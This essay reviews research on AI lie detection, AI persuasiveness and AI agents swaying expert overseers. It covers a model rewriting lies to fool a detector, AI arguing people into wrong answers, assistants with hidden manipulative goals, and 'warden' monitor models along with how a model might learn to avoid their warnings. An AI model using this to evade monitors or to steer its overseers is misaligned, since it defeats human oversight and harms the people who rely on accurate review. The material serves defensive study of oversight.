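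The researchers produced 250 games in which language models wrote nearly all of the discussion, and trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, on most of them. On 25 games it hadn't seen, the best trained version beat GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and matched Claude Opus 5.5. The same procedure produced the training and test games, so the small model may have learned the habits of the AI writers. However, every trained version also did better than the untrained model on 20 games that humans played.

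The gains from training may not carry over to other situations. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found that detectors trained on lies by AI models barely beat ones that were only prompted when tested on unfamiliar cases. Human lies may be different, but a model that catches traitors well in the game Avalon could still be poor at catching dishonest insurance claims.

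### Using a language model to fool a lie detector

A claimant whose false report might go through a lie detector could ask a language model to rewrite it first. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and a model rewrite text to evade a lie detector. The detector, a fine-tuned ModernBERT network, correctly classified about 78% of personal stories as truthful or deceptive.

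Each attacker had up to ten attempts to rewrite one story so that a lie looked true or a truth looked like a lie, while keeping the meaning and roughly the same length. After each attempt, the attacker saw the detector's verdict and confidence. The researchers used only stories that the detector had originally judged correctly with at least 80% confidence. The model was Llama 3.3, which is open and was well behind the best models by 2026.

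| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People seem to have had a working idea of how lies differ from truths. A common theory holds that real memories contain more sights, sounds and other perceptions, while invented ones contain more signs of thinking. The researchers measured this with a score that subtracts thinking words from perception words. People raised the score by 0.8 points when they disguised a lie as a truth and lowered it by 3.0 when they disguised a truth as a lie. Llama raised it by 2.3 points for lies and 2.6 for truths. Llama made larger changes than people did, but its changes almost always made a story look more truthful.

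Pfründer and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and honest may leave them poor at recognizing what deception sounds like. They also think the detector treats a statement as true unless it finds signs of lying, so a writer can remove those signs by thoroughly rewriting the statement, even without knowing what they are.

To check whether Llama was attempting the task, the researchers asked it to paraphrase the stories, with no mention of deception. After one paraphrase, 35.4% of the lies passed as true, compared with 53.8% on the first attempt when Llama was told to make them look true. Llama was therefore doing more than paraphrasing when asked to deceive, but paraphrasing alone produced about two-thirds as many successes. A liar who used a chatbot only to translate or shorten a statement might get past this detector by accident.

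The detector could still partly distinguish true stories from lies after Llama rewrote them. Given a rewritten true story and a rewritten lie, it would give the true one the higher truth score about 77% of the time. But it classified nearly all the rewritten stories as true. If everyone used the same model to polish their statements, a developer could correct for this by raising the score a statement needs to be classified as true. This would work badly if only liars used the model, because the higher threshold would then classify honest people's own writing as lies.

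The attackers in this experiment got a fast verdict on every attempt, which a person deceiving other people usually doesn't get. An automated lie detector could give a model in training the same feedback. But the model would be learning to fool the detector, and this study didn't test whether readers found the rewritten lies more believable. The study also used only one detector, so the attackers' changes may have worked because they matched its particular weaknesses, not because the attackers understood lying in general.

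### What is an accusation worth?

Even a detector with 75% accuracy produces mostly false accusations when lies are rare. Suppose it is right about 75% of lies and 75% of truths, and that 5% of the statements it judges are lies. Out of 2,000 statements, it catches 75 of the 100 lies. It also accuses 475 of the 1,900 honest statements. The chance that an accusation is right is

75 / (75 + 475) ≈ 14%

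The detector would need to be 95% accurate for half of its accusations to be right. Loconte and colleagues' review shows that real detectors also perform poorly when a dataset has many more truths than lies, or the reverse. When 90% of the statements were of one kind, average accuracy was 83.6%, while a program that always gave the more common answer would have scored 90%.

A developer can raise the threshold so that the detector flags fewer statements. If the scores of truths and lies follow normal distributions, a threshold that flags only 1% of honest statements would flag 19 of them and about 16 of the 100 lies. Nearly half of the flagged statements would then be lies, but the detector would miss about 84 lies.

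Whether this is useful depends on what happens after an accusation. An insurer that asked the 550 people in the first example for a receipt would find most of the lies and inconvenience about a quarter of its customers. If it refused to pay any of the 550, it would wrong 475 honest people. An AI assistant that refused to help everyone it suspected would also wrong honest people.

### How people respond to the machine's verdict

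One common safeguard is to let a person make the final decision. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a program alone was right 69% of the time. When people could adjust or overrule its verdicts, accuracy fell to chance.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues then tested whether people would use a detector better if they knew how accurate and how confident it was. Their 373 participants each read ten statements about events such as car accidents and operations, whose writers might have lied to get more money from an insurer. Each statement came with a verdict from an invented AI system. Half the verdicts were "truthful" and half were "deceptive", with varying confidence, and participants were told that the system was either 54% or 89% accurate.

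People followed the accurate system more closely, as they should. But they departed further from its verdicts when it was more confident, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying. This may be partly due to how participants answered, because someone who always placed the slider near the middle would be further from a confident verdict than from a less confident one. Their involvement either made the system's results worse or had no effect.

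The researchers found that people who overestimated their own ability to detect lies accounted for some of the effect. They also suggest that participants were reluctant to call someone a liar because the accusation is serious and often damaging in ordinary life. This fits another experiment they describe, in which people were less willing to accuse others without an AI system's support. Those who chose to ask for the system's verdict were also more likely to accept an accusation than those who saw it automatically.

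A detector could do harm if a person rejects a good accusation because it feels unfair, or uses a bad one as permission to act on a suspicion they already had. In the insurance example with 5% lies, someone who acted on a bad accusation would usually be acting against an honest person.

### Why does accuracy stop at about 75%?

One explanation is that lies leave only weak signs in language. Researchers measure a sign's strength as the distance, g, between its average in truths and its average in lies, in standard deviations. The best accuracy from that sign alone is Φ(g/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. An earlier pooled analysis of single word-based signs gave g = 0.26, which corresponds to a best accuracy of 55%.

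A program can do better by combining signs. If k signs are independent and each has a distance of g, their combined distance is g√k.

| Independent signs with g = 0.26 | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 25 | 74% |
| 100 | 90% |

Weak signs alone therefore don't limit accuracy to 75%. But real signs overlap. A statement with many names and places is also likely to be long and contain many checkable details, so counting all of these adds much less than the table implies. This overlap would explain why better text processing brings only small gains. Programs have probably already found most of the signs in the wording of a single statement.

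Poor labels could also hide progress. If a quarter of the labels in a test were wrong, even a perfect detector would score only 75%. A detector that was really right 85% of the time would score 75% if about 14% of the labels were wrong and the errors were random.

Bad labels make it hard to say where the limit is, but they don't seem to be the only reason for it. If they were the main problem, detectors should do best on datasets where researchers had verified every statement. In Loconte and colleagues' review, accuracy on these datasets was 5.7 points lower than on those where participants had only been told to lie or be truthful, and 5.2 points higher than on those where researchers inferred the labels from something like a court decision. These comparisons adjust for other differences between studies, but the adjustment doesn't always work well. For the least reliable kind of labels, it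 gives an accuracy of 12.8%, far worse than guessing, and the researchers advise caution about that figure.

The third explanation is that detectors are given too little context. A single statement is hard for anyone to judge on its own, and there is some evidence that models do better with more context. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) tested lie detection in another hidden-role game and found that a large language model did better when it was also given the earlier conversation. Older types of detector, including ones based on BERT, didn't improve. The extra text may help only a system that can work out how one remark relates to another.

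The blog post *Lie detection and language models* (Philosophy bear, 2026) gives a more dramatic example. It uses a collection from Miami University in which 80 people each talked about someone they liked and someone they disliked, once honestly and once pretending to feel the opposite. With enough information, a current language model identified the speaker's real feelings with up to 94% accuracy. Markowitz and Levine mention an earlier study in which models such as GPT-4o were only slightly better than chance on statements from the same collection.

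The models also differed, so more information may not explain all of the improvement, and 94% was the best result, not a typical one. Every speaker in the collection gave the same four kinds of statement, so a judge who knew the pattern and could compare the statements would have an advantage that is rare in real life. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling of 75% for everything a person says.

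Weak signs of lying seem to best explain why detectors are limited on isolated statements, but that limit may not apply when they have more context. An insurer's program that reads one accident report works under conditions close to those in which detectors reach this limit. A model that works with the same engineer for months can compare what she says about her reviews with how long she takes over them and which faults she finds. If she says that she read all 40 files but the log shows that she opened only three, the model doesn't need to find anything suspicious in her wording.

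## How persuasive are today's models, and would it work on an overseer?

To benefit from knowing that its overseer is tired, a model still has to get her to approve something she would otherwise reject. The most direct evidence on how well models change people's minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026). In its four experiments, humans and AI systems tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations.

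In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics. The researchers instructed the AI persuaders, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to persuade people by giving them information.

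The researchers tried hard to find humans who could win. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues and paid them for about eight hours of research. Finally, they hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performer in each group won £1,000.

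The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Even the most persuasive person in the first two experiments, a debater, moved ratings by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI systems. The researchers couldn't detect differences in skill among the elite debaters. This fits Gietelink Oldenziel's view that no small group of people is far better at persuasion than everyone else. But it doesn't show that the debaters were close to the limit of what is possible, since the AI systems' average effect was larger than any debater's.

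### Where the lead came from

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply on average and took about 95 seconds. The AI systems wrote 294 words and answered in less than a second. To find out how much length and speed mattered, the researchers made some AI systems write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters.

Forty-three of the debaters also spent eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After coaching, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be chance. The unrestricted AI still beat them by 4.1 points. When the AI had to write at human speed and length, the difference was 0.0 points, with an uncertainty range of about 1.7 points either way.

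The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, while the unrestricted AI made about 37. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. People also rated the slower AI much lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. The gap in ratings for how well it understood them was only about half as large.

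The AI lost its entire lead when it had to write 55-word messages, so the lead seems to come from the volume of information. If the AI had found a psychological trick that works on people in a few words, it should have kept some of that lead. Even with the restriction, it was as persuasive as coached champion debaters, which takes a lot of skill.

It is less clear why volume helps. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a listener cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The experiments don't let us distinguish between these explanations. Because length and speed were reduced together, we also can't tell which mattered more.

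Accuracy seems to have mattered little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did. Listeners were hardly more likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). People therefore did no better at spotting false claims in a live argument than in the laboratory studies of lie detection.

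### Money, and what people still believed months later

In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised £824,297 for the same charity over seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. So the AI's advantage held for actual donations as well as survey answers.

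The sums were small, and an experiment with more money at stake had a different result. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another person, but neither conversation changed how people divided the money. The result might differ because the sum was larger, because the AI's role was to advise, or because participants knew whether they were talking to an AI or a person.

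Most of the persuasion also wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants to rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people who did so, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the true remaining effect could be zero. People who received another £1 bonus gave about the same amount regardless of which conversation they had had.

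### Persuading people of something false

The AI systems in these experiments could win with true information. A model trying to get its overseer to accept bad work would have to make a false claim convincing. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a quiz. Participants answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most participants chatted with a persuader, who was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Some persuaders were people, who earned money for succeeding, and the AI persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

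| Persuader | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.2% |
| Human, arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude, arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Human, arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude, arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive than people both when it argued for the truth and when it argued for a wrong answer, and its safety training didn't prevent it from misleading people. Its false arguments lowered the share of correct answers by 15 percentage points, so about one in five people who would have been right chose the wrong answer, compared with about one in nine for human persuaders. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 also misled people more successfully than the humans had, but it had no clear advantage when it argued for the truth.

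At the first question of the quiz, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human, but this lead shrank by about a point with each further question. It shrank mostly because people followed Claude to wrong answers less often. When someone stayed confident in the right answer although Claude had argued for the wrong one, they followed it less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. People may have forgiven human errors more easily, or noticed the AI's repetitive style.

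Liu and colleagues also found that Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and that this explained part of its advantage. But in the experiments with debaters, the AI systems used fewer such words than people did and still won, so a confident tone doesn't seem to be a general explanation.

### Do manipulative tactics help?

A persuader can argue for a falsehood without making anyone feel guilty or afraid. In a 2025 trial with 233 people, Sahand Sabour and colleagues compared a neutral assistant with two that had a hidden, harmful goal, one of which also had psychological tactics to use. In financial decisions, the hidden goal made people more likely to move towards the harmful option, but the tactics did not add to the effect. People moved towards that option about 36% of the time with the neutral assistant, 62% with the hidden goal alone and 60% with the tactics as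 well.

Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini 3 Pro had similar results. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight kinds of manipulative tactic in its replies, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one of these tactics when the researchers had told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they had given it only the hidden goal. Both versions of Gemini changed people's minds about policy more often than slanted information cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not significant.

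The instructions did help in a few cases. Gemini was more likely to strengthen people's existing views about investments, and to reverse their preference between two food supplements, when it was instructed to manipulate them. People changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it disparaged some other group. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference, because Gemini might have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

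An overseer who searched a model's messages for emotional pressure could therefore miss most of what was influencing people. A calm, selective list of facts might persuade people just as well and would look much more like ordinary help.

### Why elections don't look like the experiments

The researchers who tested the debaters suggest several reasons why Tadepalli found so little sign of AI persuasion outside studies. A persuader first has to reach people, and phone networks and websites try to block automated accounts. People also give politics limited attention. The study's participants were paid and had agreed to a long written conversation, which few voters would agree to have with a campaign.

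Some arithmetic shows how much this reduces the effect. Suppose a campaign gets 5% of voters to have one such conversation, and each changes their view as much as participants did. The average change across all voters is then

0.05 × 12.9 ≈ 0.6 points on the day

0.05 × 1.9 ≈ 0.1 points several months later

Nobody could distinguish a shift of a tenth of a point from everything else that affects an election, so the lack of visible effects is compatible with the laboratory results. The effects might last or build up if people talked to persuasive systems every week, but no experiment has tested this.

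Linch, who assessed current models for Forethought, argues that superhuman manipulation may still come soon. One reason to take this seriously is that the systems that beat the debaters had only a prompt telling them how to persuade. Training models to persuade could make them more persuasive, and developers have since released stronger models.

The source of the present lead is a reason for doubt. Going from 12 claims per conversation to 37 came with a gain of 4.2 points. If every doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, then each is worth

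4.2 / log₂(37/12) ≈ 2.6 points

To double its total effect to about 26 points this way, a model would have to double its number of claims five more times, to almost 1,200 in one conversation, which nobody would read. To talk almost anyone into almost anything, it would have to improve in some other way, such as by choosing much better arguments for each person. The experiments can't rule that out, but they don't show it happening yet.

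Most of the obstacles to persuading voters are in getting them to have a conversation at all. Overseers are already in one, since their job is to read what the model writes.

### How an overseer differs from a volunteer

Overseers have some advantages over the participants in these studies. They may know that the model could mislead them, and they can test a program, open a file or ask a colleague. Participants in the quiz had agreed not to search the web, and those in the policy experiments had only their partner's word for each claim. The software maintainer in the AI Security Institute's incident had more information and refused the agent's code.

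Knowledge of the subject also helps protect people. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a lot about the policy under discussion and 7.0 among those who knew little. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested AI investment advice with 240 people. Self-described advanced or expert investors moved less towards the AI's advice than the others did, although they rated it higher on moral trust. Overseers often lack this protection, since an engineer reviewing a proof or specialised code may be closer to a beginner than to an expert.

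An overseer might work with a model for months, which could make her harder or easier to manipulate. Quiz takers learned to distrust Claude within ten questions, but they became more cautious when they were confident that it was wrong. An overseer who can't tell which claims are false wouldn't learn caution this way, and may come to trust the model because it is honest about the small things she can check.

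Persuasion fades over time, which protects voters much more than overseers. A voter has months to return to an earlier view before an election, but an engineer may approve a change minutes after reading the argument for it. If the change gives an agent access to a customer database, the agent keeps that access even after the engineer has forgotten why she agreed.

The finding about volume probably carries over best to overseers, because they have little time and agents produce long reports. A company could therefore limit an agent to a short summary, with a link to a test result or file for each claim. Judging by the debaters, this would bring the agent's persuasiveness down to about that of a very good human advocate. A strict word limit would also leave out information the overseer needs, so she would have to be able to ask for more.

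The size of the effects carries over much less well. We can't use a 13-point change in support for a policy to predict how often an engineer would approve a bad program. We can more easily say which decisions would be most at risk. Suppose an overseer approves a change when her confidence in it is above 50 out of 100, her confidence varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 20, and persuasion adds 13 points. For borderline changes, with an average of 50, approvals would rise from 50% to 74%. For changes that look bad, with an average of 10, they would rise from 2% to 9%. These numbers are invented, but under most assumptions like them, persuasion adds the most approvals when the case is close. Many of the decisions companies still leave to people are close ones, since programs can settle many of the clear cases.

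### Experts and the coin toss

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin on close decisions of this sort. Fifty professionals used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, to estimate from data whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. They made four choices about the analysis, then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it.

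Each choice had two reasonable options. One choice was whether to measure the farms' success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A coin toss, which the participants didn't know about, decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly for its side, could not falsify data, and had to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

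On the four analytical choices, participants took the agent's side 86% of the time. Without any influence, they would have matched the coin about half the time. If the agent settled a share d of the choices and the rest matched by luck half the time, then

d + (1 − d)/2 = 0.86, so d = 0.72

The coin therefore determined almost three-quarters of the choices. Even participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other option.

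The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend expansion, which could be chance in such a small group. But the sides it had taken on the earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An overseer who checks only the final decision may not notice that smaller choices have already settled it.

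Asking the participants would not have revealed the agent's influence. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, and more than half said the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A company that asked its reviewers why they had approved something could get sensible reasons and never learn that the agent had supplied them.

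Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) gives evidence against what it describes as the usual assumption, that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The results don't show that an agent could lead experts into a clear mistake, because both options in the study were defensible and following the agent was a reasonable way to save time. Herdağdelen and colleagues can't say whether participants found the agent's arguments convincing or just went along with them. The sample was small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, as KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the study, points out.

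The participants also had no reason to suspect the agent, since they were analysts getting help with a task and nobody had asked them to look for bias. A safety tester would probably follow an agent less often, but an engineer who uses the same agent every day to write and review code is much more like the people in this study.

A company could use a coin toss to look for this problem. When a decision has more than one reasonable answer, it could sometimes have the agent argue for an option chosen at random, then count how often reviewers agree. If they nearly always do, their approval adds little independent judgement. The company would have to tell reviewers that it sometimes does this, and knowing it might make them more careful.

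### A second model that warns the user

Telling people to be careful may not be enough. Requarth's (2026) column *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* reports research finding that warning people about a biased AI doesn't help them avoid its effects. The column also describes a neuroscientist who gets AI feedback on her grant proposals and isn't worried about its influence because her "mind is active".

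A more specific warning seems to work better. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a second model that reads a conversation as it happens and privately advises the user when it suspects manipulation. It can't block anything or see the first model's private reasoning. Each of the 120 participants made four decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, with an AI's help. In two of them, the AI had a hidden goal that went against the user's interests.

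People did what the manipulative AI wanted 65.4% of the time without the second model, which the researchers call a warden, and 30.4% of the time with it. The manipulative AI was the more capable of the two models, so a company might be able to use an older, trusted model to watch a newer one. In simulations where language models also played the users, the manipulator's success rate fell from 34.7% to 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the simulated user, and to 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. The simulated users often behaved differently from real ones, though, so the experiment with people is better evidence.

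One of the four decisions was close to real oversight. A coding agent setting up a website tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder. The warden reduced the agent's success rate by 39 percentage points. The warden helped least in the hiring decision, where the 19-point reduction could have been due to chance.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. In the hiring decision, for example, the warden sometimes flagged an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. Whether a warden helps overall depends on how common manipulation is. If 20 of 1,000 conversations are manipulative, the warden prevents about 7 bad decisions and causes about 84. If both kinds of error are equally bad, it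 does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative.

A false alarm might lead an overseer to spend a few minutes checking a file, whereas wrongly granting access could be disastrous. In the website task, people who received a false alarm usually still offered the agent narrower help, such as the one file it needed. A company could switch the warden on only for important requests, where a few unnecessary checks matter less.

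It isn't clear whether the warden worked because its advice was useful or because people became more careful when something was watching the conversation. Wachowiak and colleagues also gave some of the manipulative AIs a short profile of the user's personality and knowledge, but this didn't clearly help them. The study may have been too small to detect an effect, and a short questionnaire reveals much less about a person than months of working with them.

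The manipulative AI hadn't trained against the warden. If a model could try many messages and see which ones set off a warning, it might learn to avoid the warnings without becoming any more honest. Llama 3.3 did something similar when it rewrote lies to get past an automatic lie detector. A company that uses a warden would have reason to keep the warden's verdicts out of the training of the model it monitors, and to check some of the conversations that set off no warning.
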